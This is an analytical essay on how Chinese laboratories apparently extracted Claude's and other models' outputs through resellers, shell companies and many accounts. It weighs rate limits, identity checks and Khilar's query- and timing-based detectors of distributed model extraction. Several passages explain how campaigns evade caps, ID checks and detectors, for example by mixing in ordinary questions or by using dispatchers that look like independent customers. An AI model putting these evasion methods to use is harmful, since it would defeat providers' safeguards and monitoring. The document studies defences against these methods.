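Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that the service exists to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training. That is plausible, but a reseller could also leave out Chinese models because customers can easily get them elsewhere. Anthropic does not say how much traffic the service carried or whether it found the exchanges in MiniMax's training data.

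SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. Applications and routing services had logged these conversations. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for its distillation work and to monitor training runs, but it didn't need an account to buy the logged conversations. No ban, identity check or rate limit aimed at SenseTime could have prevented the purchase. To prevent it, Anthropic would have had to stop the intermediaries from keeping or selling their logs.

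It is unclear how common such sales are. Some Chinese developers told Qian that stations make their real profit from the logs and offer cheap access only to attract customers. She calls this unverified, but notes that collections of Claude's reasoning circulate openly online with no clear origin. If the developers are right, any ordinary user of a transfer station may be supplying training data.

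### How low a rate limit would have to be

A rate limit is the simplest restriction to enforce because the provider only has to count requests. Anthropic's figures can be used to estimate how different limits would have affected four campaigns. The last three columns of the table show how many more accounts each campaign would have needed to maintain its volume under a cap on daily requests per account. The caps are illustrative, not any provider's actual limits.

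| Campaign | Requests per day | Accounts | Daily average per account | Cap of 500 | Cap of 100 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay, ten days | 30,000 | 5,380 | 6 | None | None | None |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 20,000 | 1,500 | 13 | None | None | 500 |
| Zhipu's reasoning extraction, ten days | 77,000 | 273 | 280 | None | 500 | 7,400 |
| Alibaba, peak day | 3 million | 3,500 | 860 | 2,500 | 26,500 | 296,500 |

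A cap of 500 would have affected only Alibaba, and a cap of 100 would have affected only Alibaba and Zhipu. Even a cap of 10 would not have forced Moonshot to add any accounts.

These averages assume that every account was active throughout and that requests were spread evenly. Alibaba's figure is the most reliable, since Anthropic gives the number of accounts and requests for the same peak. Zhipu rotated through its accounts, and if only a tenth were active at any time, each active account would have sent requests at a rate of about 2,800 a day. Anthropic also attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over what seems to be the same ten days. If the 273 accounts carried all of those, they averaged about 1,100 a day each, and a cap of 500 would have affected Zhipu too. For Moonshot, Anthropic's three-month total averages about 250,000 requests a day. If the same 5,380 accounts had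 handled them all, each would have averaged 46 a day, still under a cap of 100.

Ordinary developers would run into these caps sooner than Moonshot or Xiaomi. A coding agent can use dozens of requests on one task, so a cap of ten would stop it partway through and a cap of 100 would allow only a few tasks a day. Wu and colleagues made about 185 calls to each official model in one round of their study, which would have taken two days under a cap of 100. In the second round, they wanted all the official answers on the same day. A small company whose support assistant handles 200 conversations a day, with five messages each, would need about 1,000 requests, twice what a cap of 500 allows.

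Extra accounts also cost too little to deter a large company. At an assumed $30 each, the 26,500 accounts that Alibaba would have needed under a cap of 100 would have cost about $800,000. A single day at Alibaba's peak volume would cost about $620,000 at the list prices used earlier. A copier with modest aims would need very few accounts. Under the same cap, 50 could collect 5,000 answers in one day, which is the size of the Shanghai Jiao Tong University dataset.

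Per-account caps have some value. A campaign that needs 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500 leaves more shared payment methods and coordinated timing for the provider to find. A provider can also start new accounts on a low limit and raise it as they build a history. This would slow the bulk use of new accounts, but it would also restrict new customers somewhat, and someone with a stolen API key could avoid it by using the owner's higher limit.

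A cap on the whole organisation would have restricted all four campaigns, but the provider would first have had to work out which accounts belonged together. Anthropic says it now tries to group linked accounts rather than ban suspicious ones one at a time, and it can require suspected resellers to verify their identity.

### Resale compared with chip smuggling

In one respect, API access is much harder to control than chips. A reseller who loses an account loses very little and can replace it without moving anything, but if customs officers seize a smuggler's chip, the smuggler loses tens of thousands of dollars and has to obtain another scarce chip and move it across a border.

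A provider can cut off an account at once, wherever the user is, while a smuggled chip may run for years because its manufacturer usually can't switch it off. But account bans can be evaded. In May 2026 Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the life-science platform and worked with partners to take down the network that got round its regional blocks. The operator had access again within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Its customers went on reaching Claude through partners that kept no records. The ban therefore only interrupted the operator's access, whereas it would have lost a seized chip permanently.

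Companies that answer customers through Claude, as Moonshot did, or whose engineers rely on it to write code need accounts that work every day. Interruptions do less harm to a laboratory collecting training data, which keeps the replies it has saved and can resume a few days later. Saved transcripts are even harder to control than smuggled chips, because their owner can copy them at no cost and sell them to several laboratories.

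## Identity checks on customers, from cloud computing to Claude

Transfer stations work because a provider can see the account but not who is using it. Banks had a similar problem with money launderers, and governments required them to find out who their customers were. These know-your-customer (KYC) checks have since spread from banks to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the US Commerce Department tried to extend them to companies that rent out computing power.

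### How KYC works in banking

An American bank has to collect details such as a new customer's name, address and date of birth, and verify them against documents or independent records. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It judges how risky each customer is and investigates the riskier ones more closely. After the account opens, the bank monitors transactions and reports suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

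These rules took a long time to work. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that few banks met their reporting duties until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting then rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums between accounts or days. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime. Others hid behind shell companies. A rule that took effect in January 2024 required companies registered in the United States to tell FinCEN who controls them, but FinCEN exempted domestic companies in March 2025. Complying with financial crime rules cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

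Unauthorised distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts, much as bank customers practise "structuring" by splitting deposits to stay below a reporting threshold. A bank-style report on each large user would have missed most of those accounts.

### Egan and Heim's threshold for rented chips

When Egan and Heim wrote, Chinese companies could rent time on American chips that they were not allowed to buy. Egan and Heim opposed banning such rentals completely, because a ban would cost American cloud companies business and push Chinese customers towards other suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting, since a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. They proposed that cloud companies verify their largest customers and those customers' owners, keep records, report high-risk cases to the government, and refuse large amounts of computing to organisations on the Entity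 List unless they have a licence.

The checks would apply only to customers whose total computation reached roughly the amount used to train a leading model, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or Claude 2. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they could calculate this total without looking at a customer's code or data. Few customers would be affected, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. Orders of that size usually go through a sales team already. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it. They suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and regular reviews of it as training became more efficient.

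The proposal covered training but not inference, the running of finished models, which is what API customers pay for. Its threshold would be hard to adapt to an API. Copying a model costs much less than training one, and each of a copier's accounts can look like a small business, so there is no wide gap between copiers and other customers where a threshold could go.

Even for training, a regulator can learn less from a computation threshold now than in 2023. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by doing more computation when it answers. It cites DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The paper argues that governance should therefore extend to how companies deploy models in the cloud.

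### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for the cloud industry, with no minimum size. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have applied to American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers, storage and networks. It drew on two executive orders. The first, from January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers and quickly move to new ones. The second, from October 2023, added checks by foreign resellers and reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

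Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect and verify identifying details, including the source of payment and the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would have had to do the same for any beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. BIS decided against requiring national identity numbers because it considered that unduly burdensome. The draft text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would also have required American providers to ensure that their foreign resellers ran equivalent checks. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed or was last used.

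The rule probably would not have covered an ordinary model API. It applied to services on which a customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined", while an API customer can only send requests to a model that the provider has chosen. But BIS read the definition broadly, to include proxy services, which pass internet traffic through another computer, and content delivery networks, which store copies of web content near the people viewing it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, objected that customers can't really run software on a content delivery network. It warned that the definition could cover almost any online service where people enter information. An AI company that let API customers run their own code alongside the model would have found it harder to argue that the rule did not apply.

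The rule could also have affected transfer stations indirectly, because they run on rented servers, some of which Team Cymru found in the United States. A foreign operator renting a server directly from an American company would have had to identify itself to that company, though the AI provider would not necessarily have learned the operator's identity.

BIS does not appear to have finished the rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an index of federal rules, still showed no final version in February 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order that was the basis for the provisions on foreign resellers and AI training, according to a March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo, the government's publications site. The same notice still lists the 2021 order, so the Commerce Department may have the authority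 to revive the rest of the rule.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its November 2026 rule on remote access, it mentioned chips and servers but not model APIs.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic check

OpenAI announced its own identity check, called Verified Organization, in April 2025. Customers would need a government-issued ID to use certain future models through the API (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs*). According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some products now require a check on the business, some a check on an individual, and some both. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official registration or tax records and screen it for risk. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open verified accounts in bulk.

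Anthropic introduced identity verification for Claude in 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says this happens when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety and compliance measures. The company's September report adds signs that someone is reselling Claude without permission and signs that an account is operating from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic had tightened its checks on education and research accounts by February, according to Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities*.

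The table compares these checks with the Commerce Department's proposal.

| | Commerce proposal, 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When** | Before a foreign customer's account opens | Before use of certain products, models or features | Before use of certain capabilities, or after signs of abuse |
| **Individuals** | Name, address, payment details, email, phone, internet addresses | Physical photo ID, selfie if requested | Physical photo ID, possibly a live selfie |
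| **Companies** | The same details, plus where the company is registered | Legal name, address and contact details; registration number and documents if requested | Legal name, address and registration number, plus photo ID |
| **Owners** | Anyone with substantial control or at least 25 percent | Not among the listed details | Not among the listed details |
| **If the check fails** | Provider must have a procedure, such as extra monitoring or closure | Customer keeps existing access | Ban, if signs of abuse prompted the check |

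Missing ownership information matters more for Anthropic, because it restricts access by ownership. In September 2025 it barred organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in regions it does not serve, wherever the organisations are based. Anthropic can use a registration number to look up a company's owners only if the public register lists them accurately. Otherwise it has to infer ownership from other evidence, as it did when it matched request metadata to the staff of Chinese laboratories.

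### How a copier could pass

Anthropic checks suspected resellers only after its systems detect suspicious activity, so the check can't stop a copier whose traffic looks normal. OpenAI can check customers earlier, but only for some products, and customers who fail keep the access they already had. US agencies allege that DeepSeek copied GPT-5, which OpenAI released four months after announcing its checks. If the agencies are right, the checks did not prevent the copying, although DeepSeek may have avoided them by using a cloud platform, a reseller or an account that needed no verification.

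Most of the accounts Anthropic describes seem to have relied on crude deception, such as false identities and stolen cards. Asking for a physical passport and a live selfie should stop many of these, or at least make them more expensive. These checks do much less against stolen API keys, because the key's real owner may already have passed them. In one case in the September report, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

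A station could also pay people to open accounts with genuine documents that match their faces. The September report describes a related scheme in which a China-based studio filled its dating apps with AI personas, then recruited gig workers to make the live video calls that persuaded users the apps were authentic. The workers used the calls to deceive customers rather than to pass identity checks, but the case shows that hiring people to appear on camera is practical.

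Paying real people to pass the checks might not cost much either. If Alibaba had paid a different person $100 to verify each of the 3,500 accounts it used at its peak, the total would have been $350,000, a little over half the list price of one day's exchanges at that volume. The $100 is an assumption, and recruiting thousands of people in supported countries would take time and attract attention. Investigators could also question each of these people, which they couldn't do with a made-up identity.

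A copier that uses a shell company needs far fewer people. The company can have a genuine registration number, a real address and a representative with a valid passport, and so meet every requirement Anthropic lists for an organisation. A reseller like the one Anthropic attributes to MiniMax might well pass the identity check.

Even an accurate identity check on a reseller does not identify the reseller's customers. Anthropic investigated one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. Anthropic inferred this from the customer's messages, and checking the reseller's passport would not have revealed it.

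In 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, concluded that making cloud providers verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites this finding against KYC, and it had reason to stress it because its members would have had to pay for the checks. The finding concerns hackers, who may need a server only briefly. A laboratory that relays its customers' requests through Claude needs working accounts for months, which gives a provider more chances to check them. The finding applies better to a laboratory that wants only a few thousand good answers.

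### What stronger checks would catch

A provider could ask every business customer to name its beneficial owners. This would catch subsidiaries that use their own names and companies that are careless about their paperwork, but not a company whose registered owner is secretly acting for somebody else. If five people each own 20 percent of a company, none of them meets the 25 percent threshold, and the provider has to work out whether any of them has substantial control.

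AI companies can demand ownership details as a condition of service, but they can't compel foreign governments to keep accurate registers or inspect a company's offices. Egan and Heim suggested that a government team could investigate some customers itself, reasoning that few organisations buy computing on the scale they had in mind. There are far too many API customers for this approach, but officials could concentrate on new companies with unusually heavy use.

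Checks by resellers would help most with cloud platforms and routing services, which have contracts with the AI companies. A provider could require these resellers to verify their customers and could end the contract if they did not. This might have caught the overseas entities through which ByteDance and Ant Group reportedly gained access to Claude. It would do little about transfer stations, which have no permission to resell and attract customers partly by not checking who they are. The 2024 proposal required American providers to enforce the checks on foreign resellers, and the Commerce Department to supervise the providers. This can work only if providers know who their resellers are.

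If providers shared lists of banned customers, it would be harder to move between providers, as Zhipu did when Fable's safeguards spoiled its results. Lists of names would catch only people who reused an identity, so providers would also have to share payment details, internet addresses and patterns of use. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, according to Neowin.

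Competitors who exchange information about customers may break US antitrust law. Egan and Heim thought this was manageable, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats. They recommended similar official guidance for computing providers. They also mentioned private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. Someone would still have to run the system and hear appeals, because one provider's mistake could shut a legitimate customer out of every participating provider.

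### The privacy objection

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected mainly that the 2024 rule would affect far more people than it targeted. A provider had to verify only foreign customers, but it could not know who was foreign without collecting information about everyone. The coalition compared this to requiring a licence to use the internet. It predicted that customers would move to providers outside the United States or give up privacy services such as proxies.

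The coalition also disputed the Commerce Department's estimate that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. It cited a survey in which banks reported spending 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review. A bank's review can involve much more than confirming a name and address, so the cost of a basic cloud check would probably be closer to the department's figure. But investigating the owners of a foreign company could cost as much as the banks reported.

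Some commenters on an earlier version of the plan wanted to be sure that it would comply with European and Californian privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for collecting personal data and limits collection to what is necessary. A legal obligation counts as a basis only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a provider following an American KYC rule would need another basis, such as its legitimate interest in preventing abuse. Using a selfie to confirm someone's identity raises a further problem, because the GDPR generally prohibits using biometric data for this purpose without explicit consent or another specific exception.

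The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had tried to make the proposal consistent with such laws, and that the information was either not protected by them or covered by exemptions. This reply did not settle the matter for European customers, who might also object that the stated purpose of the records was to help with requests from American law enforcement.

The AI companies' checks raise similar concerns on a smaller scale. Some Claude users worried that Anthropic would store their documents or use them for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic says its contractor Persona holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic does not train models on them and discloses them to outsiders only when the law requires it. Checks can also wrongly lock people out, as one developer with a Taiwanese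 ID complained in *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum.

Supporters of KYC reply that most people would never need to be checked. Egan and Heim would limit thorough checks to a few very large customers, which have already given their banks much the same information. This is a good answer for rented chips, because a large training run is hard to hide from the company that bills for it.

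The case for checking only large customers is much weaker for an API. If a provider verified only accounts that sent at least 1,000 requests a day, most of the accounts that Alibaba and Moonshot used could have stayed below the threshold, while a small company with a busy support assistant would have had to submit identity documents. A provider can spare such customers by checking only suspicious accounts, as Anthropic partly does, but it needs a reliable way to identify those accounts from their requests.

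## An experiment in detecting copying from queries alone

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) says that AI companies find suspicious accounts mainly through metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, as Anthropic did. A careful copier can hide those signs. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested what a provider could still learn from the queries alone if nothing else connected the accounts.

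Most earlier detectors examined one account at a time. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* sets two requirements for any method that uses only the distribution of a customer's queries: it must let ordinary customers use the model freely, and it must catch copiers. A campaign spread over thousands of accounts makes it hard to meet both, because each account sends only a few dozen unremarkable questions. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared a whole window of traffic, which could come from many accounts, with the provider's past traffic. Khilar also searched within the window for groups of accounts whose topics change together.

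### How the experiment worked

Khilar, an independent researcher, used WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each anonymised internet address as an account. Khilar designed the detectors on about one million English messages from April 2023 to April 2024 and tested them on the last 24 weeks of that period. Repeatedly adjusting a detector on the same weeks eventually produces misleadingly good results, so Khilar then froze the design and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks that had not been used to develop them.

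In each test, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 colluding ones. Together these sent about 1,640 questions a week, or about 33 each, which is typical for a WildChat user. In some campaigns the accounts sent maths problems from a public training dataset, and in others they sent programming tasks, general instructions or real users' questions. Khilar set the detectors' target false-positive rate at 1 percent, or one false alarm per hundred ordinary weeks.

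The detector converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions on similar topics get similar numbers. It combines these into a topic profile for each account and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. The result, the account's deviation, shows which topics it asks about unusually often. The detector then finds the group of accounts that deviate together most strongly and scores how concentrated that group's questions are. If the score is higher than almost any from past weeks, it raises an alarm.

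The first version had a weakness. One user who asks about nothing but chemistry homework deviates strongly without colluding with anybody, and can distract the detector from a real campaign. Khilar's improved version ignores the size of each deviation and compares only directions. For two accounts with deviations *a* and *b*, it calculates

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

This is 1 if both accounts lean towards the same topics and about 0 if their leanings are unrelated. Doubling or halving *a* doesn't change it, so fifty accounts that share an interest in maths problems still lean the same way even if they also ask about other things.

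### Why ordinary users set the limit

Ordinary users can also look coordinated. A homework deadline can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems, and a company's software may send near-identical prompts from several accounts. A detector that looks for coordinated groups will find one every week, whether or not anybody is copying the model. It will notice a copying campaign only if the campaign looks more unusual than every group of ordinary users active that week. Two providers facing the same campaign can therefore have very different chances of catching it, depending on how their ordinary users behave.

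Khilar proves a limit on any detector that sees only the queries. Let α be the false-positive rate the provider will accept. Suppose in a share π of ordinary weeks, a group of legitimate users sends queries with the same statistical pattern as the campaign, independently of everyone else's traffic. Then the detector's power, its chance of catching the campaign in a given week, cannot exceed α/π.

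The proof uses the fact that a week with the campaign looks exactly like an ordinary week in which the legitimate group appears. The detector must therefore raise an alarm equally often in both. If it does so with probability *P*, ordinary weeks with the group alone produce false alarms in a share π × *P* of all ordinary weeks. That share can't be more than α, so *P* can't be more than α/π.

If α is 1 percent and π is 10 percent, the provider accepts one false alarm in 100 ordinary weeks, and the legitimate group appears in ten of those weeks. Even if the false alarm falls in one of those ten, the detector flags the pattern only one time in ten, so it will catch the campaign at most 10 percent of the time. Accepting five false alarms in 100 weeks would raise this limit to 50 percent. With α at 1 percent, the limit reaches 100 percent, and so has no effect, if the legitimate group appears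 in 1 percent of weeks or fewer.

A provider can eventually detect any campaign that doesn't perfectly match ordinary traffic, because it can make up for weak evidence by waiting. The best possible test needs an average of about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks, where *D* measures how differently the detector's weekly scores are distributed with and without the campaign. At α = 1 percent, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so a campaign with *D* = 1 would take between four and five weeks to detect. If the copier blended in well enough to halve *D*, detection would take about nine weeks.

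It also limits how much the copier can ask. About 1.5 percent of the WildChat questions were on the kind of maths that the campaigns wanted. At that rate, a copier asking nearly 20,000 questions over twelve weeks could include about 290 on this kind of maths. Khilar calculates that the copier could add only about 51 more before becoming detectable to an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch. The number it could add grows with the square root of the total number of questions, so asking four times as many questions would only double it.

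### What the detectors caught

The table shows the share of weekly tests in which each of three detectors caught each campaign on the 17 untouched weeks. The last detector scored up to 20 groups a week instead of one.

| Campaign | First version | Directions only | Up to 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from a dataset | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same problems, half replaced by ordinary questions | 0% | 57% | 0% |
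| Real questions chosen to be hard to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Random real questions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| *False alarms without a campaign* | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

Judging accounts as a group works much better than judging them separately. On the development weeks, tests of individual accounts caught at most 1 percent of the campaigns, even though they raised false alarms in more than 5 percent of ordinary weeks. Liu and colleagues' method caught 60 percent of the maths campaigns but raised false alarms in nearly 12 percent of ordinary weeks. Khilar's first version caught 93 percent and raised false alarms in under 1 percent of ordinary weeks.

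Comparing only directions is clearly the best of the three methods when a copier mixes in ordinary questions. Its result rose from 57 percent to 89 percent with different embedding software, and to 96 percent when Khilar included all of a week's reasonably active accounts.

The high detection rates for datasets may not hold for other subjects, because all the dataset campaigns on the untouched weeks consisted of maths problems, which are rare in consumer chat. On the development weeks, the first version caught 62 percent of programming campaigns but only 1 percent of those that used a broad set of general instructions. A laboratory that wants many skills at once, as most of those Anthropic accused did, might be much harder to spot. Programming questions would probably also stand out less on an API that thousands of software companies use.

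When the first version raised an alarm on the development weeks, 94 to 100 percent of the accounts it flagged were colluding. However, it flagged only 12 to 31 percent of the colluding accounts, or 6 to 16 out of 50. Khilar recommends sending the flagged accounts to human reviewers rather than banning them automatically.

Reviewers are also necessary because the detector reacts to a coordinated shift in topic, whatever the reason. It flagged campaigns of maths questions written by people at least as often as campaigns of generated ones, and it could not distinguish a legitimate team testing a model on a standard benchmark from a copier.

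Keeping the false-positive rate low takes continual work. When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, they triggered false alarms in 12 percent of later ordinary weeks instead of 1 percent. Khilar also measured how strongly real accounts moved together, compared with the same data after shuffling the questions between accounts. The ratio rose from 1.14 in the development weeks to 2.22 in the later ones, so within months ordinary use had become considerably noisier, making a campaign harder to pick out.

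Regular updating creates a risk, because a detector that learns what is normal while a campaign is under way learns to treat the campaign as normal. In one test on the untouched weeks, this cut the detection rate of the best version from 98 to 32 percent and that of the 20-group version from 89 percent to zero. Khilar considers this the most serious threat to all the detectors. Comparing against an older, fixed set of data helped somewhat on the development weeks but produced more false alarms.

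### How much a hidden campaign could learn

A copier that avoids detection may still fail to improve its own model. To measure this, Khilar trained a small student model, SmolLM2-360M, on the questions and answers that each campaign would have collected. The model has 360 million parameters and at first solved 3.5 percent of a set of school maths problems. Training on 3,000 questions from the openly copied dataset raised its score by 10.4 percentage points.

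No campaign that escaped every detector achieved more than 42 percent of that gain. The best of them gained 4.4 points. It used maths problems that another model had rewritten to sound like real users' messages, but few of the rewrites were convincing, and the campaign had the equivalent of only 151 distinct ones. A campaign of real users' questions gained 2.2 points.

The 42 percent figure rests on little data. Khilar tested each student on 400 problems and repeated the training only twice, so the figure comes from comparing about 18 extra correct answers with about 42. The rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a frontier model might imitate users far better. The answers came from the dataset rather than from a live teacher model.

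The result also depends on what the student can already do. A somewhat larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from just 100 maths questions and no more from 900. It apparently had the skill already and only needed to learn how to present its answers. With a student like this, the copier loses almost nothing by mixing in ordinary questions. The Chinese laboratories already have very capable models, so they may be in this position for some skills. For new skills, such as long agentic tasks, the experiment with the weaker student may be the better guide.

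Even successful detection can come too late. The best detector typically caught the maths campaign in its first week, but by then the copier had collected 1,640 answers, enough to raise the student's score by about 8.8 points. That is twice what the best hidden campaign gained from 3,000 answers. A copier willing to lose its accounts could therefore gain more from one week of open collecting than from two weeks of hiding.

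The provider also can't act confidently on every weekly alarm. At a false-positive rate of nearly 2 percent a week, about a quarter of 16-week periods without a campaign had at least one false alarm. Khilar tried a stricter rule that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1 percent. Under that rule, the first version took three weeks to catch the maths campaign, and by then the student had gained 12.7 points.

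### A few copiers among many customers

The experiment made detection easier than it would be in practice. The 50 colluders were between 14 and 50 percent of the accounts in each test, whereas among 100,000 customers they would be 0.05 percent. Khilar found no usable detector when colluders were 2.5 percent of accounts or fewer, because the detectors that caught campaigns also raised too many false alarms. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic disclosed in February belonged to three separate laboratories. Even at a provider with only a million active accounts, they would together be 2.4 percent of the total.

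In simulated populations of up to 10,000 accounts, the first version's detection rate fell from 100 percent to zero as the colluders' share fell from 20 to 0.5 percent. Khilar also found that the detector failed because it picked the wrong accounts to examine. When Khilar told it which accounts were colluding, their score was still above the threshold every time.

Scoring up to 20 groups largely solved this for campaigns that did not mix in ordinary questions, but only with thresholds that Khilar set using the test data, which a real provider couldn't do. With realistic thresholds, the false-positive rate was at least 5 percent. Dividing customers into smaller batches doesn't help either, because it can separate the colluders. In 352 tests with one colluder per batch, no detector found anything.

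The improved detector performs much better with other evidence. Khilar gave it the campaign's size and 30 percent of the campaign's accounts, which a shared payment card might reveal. It recovered 96 to 100 percent of the colluders in populations of up to 10,000. Query monitoring therefore seems far more useful for extending an investigation than for starting one.

### Relayed requests

A relay is the hardest case to detect because its questions come from real people. If its accounts send the same pattern of queries as ordinary customers, a legitimate group will match them practically every week. With π at 100 percent and α at 1 percent, the detection rate can be at most 1 percent, which is no better than the false-positive rate. So a relay such as Moonshot's may be undetectable in principle from its queries alone.

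That conclusion assumes a perfect match, and Khilar did not simulate a relay to test how closely a real one would match. A single account that carries several people's conversations may switch subjects more often than one person would. A relay that forwards only the most valuable requests would also have an unusual mix of requests. A provider might be able to detect either pattern.

The provider can also run an experiment, slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether the work moves to other accounts. Because the provider picks the times at random, changes in ordinary traffic can't explain a consistent response. In Khilar's simulations, the test exposed every campaign that shifted its work, as long as some of its accounts were outside the slowed group. But it took twelve weeks and also flagged a legitimate team with automatic backup accounts in 82 to 98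 percent of runs.

### How far the results apply to real APIs

WildChat records people chatting, while much API traffic comes from software that sends the same instructions thousands of times. Legitimate API customers may therefore look more coordinated than chat users, which would make copying campaigns harder to detect. Internet addresses are also an imperfect substitute for accounts, since people can share an address or use several. Khilar left out accounts with fewer than ten questions a week in most tests, although a patient copier might well use them.

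Khilar's detectors used only the topics of the questions, but a provider can also examine writing style, repeated instructions and the model's reaction to a request. Alibaba's accounts all used the same fixed instruction, and Khilar's first version caught 94 percent of the campaigns from the development week that wrapped their maths problems in a shared template.

Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the outcome of each; 74 were wrong. The main unknown is how coordinated legitimate customers are on a commercial API. Khilar published a program that measures this, but only the providers have the logs to run it on.

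### Finding the rest of a campaign from timing

In November 2026 Khilar published a second study, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, which tests a clue that does not depend on what customers ask. It uses only the times when each request arrived and when the model finished answering. A campaign needs a dispatcher, the software that decides which account sends each request, and many dispatchers leave a recognisable timing pattern.

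Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each waits for an answer before sending its next request. There can never be more than eight requests in progress, so when one account is busy, others tend to be idle. With 40 independent customers, the total would rise and fall much more freely. Khilar measures this by dividing the variance of the total number of requests in progress by the sum of the variances for the individual accounts. Independent accounts give a ratio of about 1. If the eight programs are each busy 80 percent of the time and choose accounts at random, the ratio is

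(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8/40) ≈ 0.20

The total then varies only a fifth as much as it would with independent customers. Other dispatchers produce different patterns. For example, one that works through a list of accounts in a fixed order creates a wave of activity that travels along the list.

Timing is most useful once a provider has identified part of a campaign. Khilar started with 20 percent of a group's accounts and ranked all the others by how well their timing fitted the group's. With 20 minutes of data from 742 accounts on a test server, a random account from the group ranked above a random unrelated one 92 to 100 percent of the time across four common kinds of setup. The results were just as good when Khilar added simulated campaigns to real records of 1,611 to 3,069 active accounts on Chutes, a public service that runs AI models.

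This fills a gap left by the first study, whose detector identified only 12 to 31 percent of the colluders. It is also fast enough to be useful. Khilar cites Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) as reporting that its classifiers often ban accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. A provider could use that time to find accounts whose questions had not exposed them. It would still have to check the list before banning anybody, because in an earlier run with 40 accounts that a dispatcher chose at random, 28 percent of the top-ranked accounts were unrelated to the group.

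Searching without a starting point worked much less well. On the Chutes records, the detector failed to find a simulated campaign among all the accounts in any of the three hours that Khilar examined. It did find a real group of 46 accounts that each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, counts far too similar to be chance. A later search of only the busier accounts found another group of 56. Khilar couldn't tell who ran either group or whether they were doing anything wrong.

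A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same timing as a copying campaign. If there are ten such companies for every campaign, only one alarm in eleven will point to a campaign. The provider can tell from timing that accounts share software, but it needs other evidence to tell whether they are copying the model.

Some ways of distributing requests produce exactly the same timing as independent customers, and Khilar proves that no timing test can detect them. Hiding in this way can slow a campaign. In simulations with a limit of three requests a minute per account and only eight requests running at once, the best hidden campaign kept 55 to 61 percent of its normal speed. Per-account rate limits can therefore increase the slowdown from hiding, even when they don't stop a campaign. But a copier that could run 40 requests at once kept 83 to 87 percent, and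 under a looser limit hiding caused almost no slowdown.

The Chutes tests also covered only accounts that sent at least ten requests in an hour. Alibaba's accounts averaged about 36 an hour at their peak, enough to qualify. The accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about six requests a day, so a provider would need to collect far more than 20 minutes of data to learn anything from their timing.

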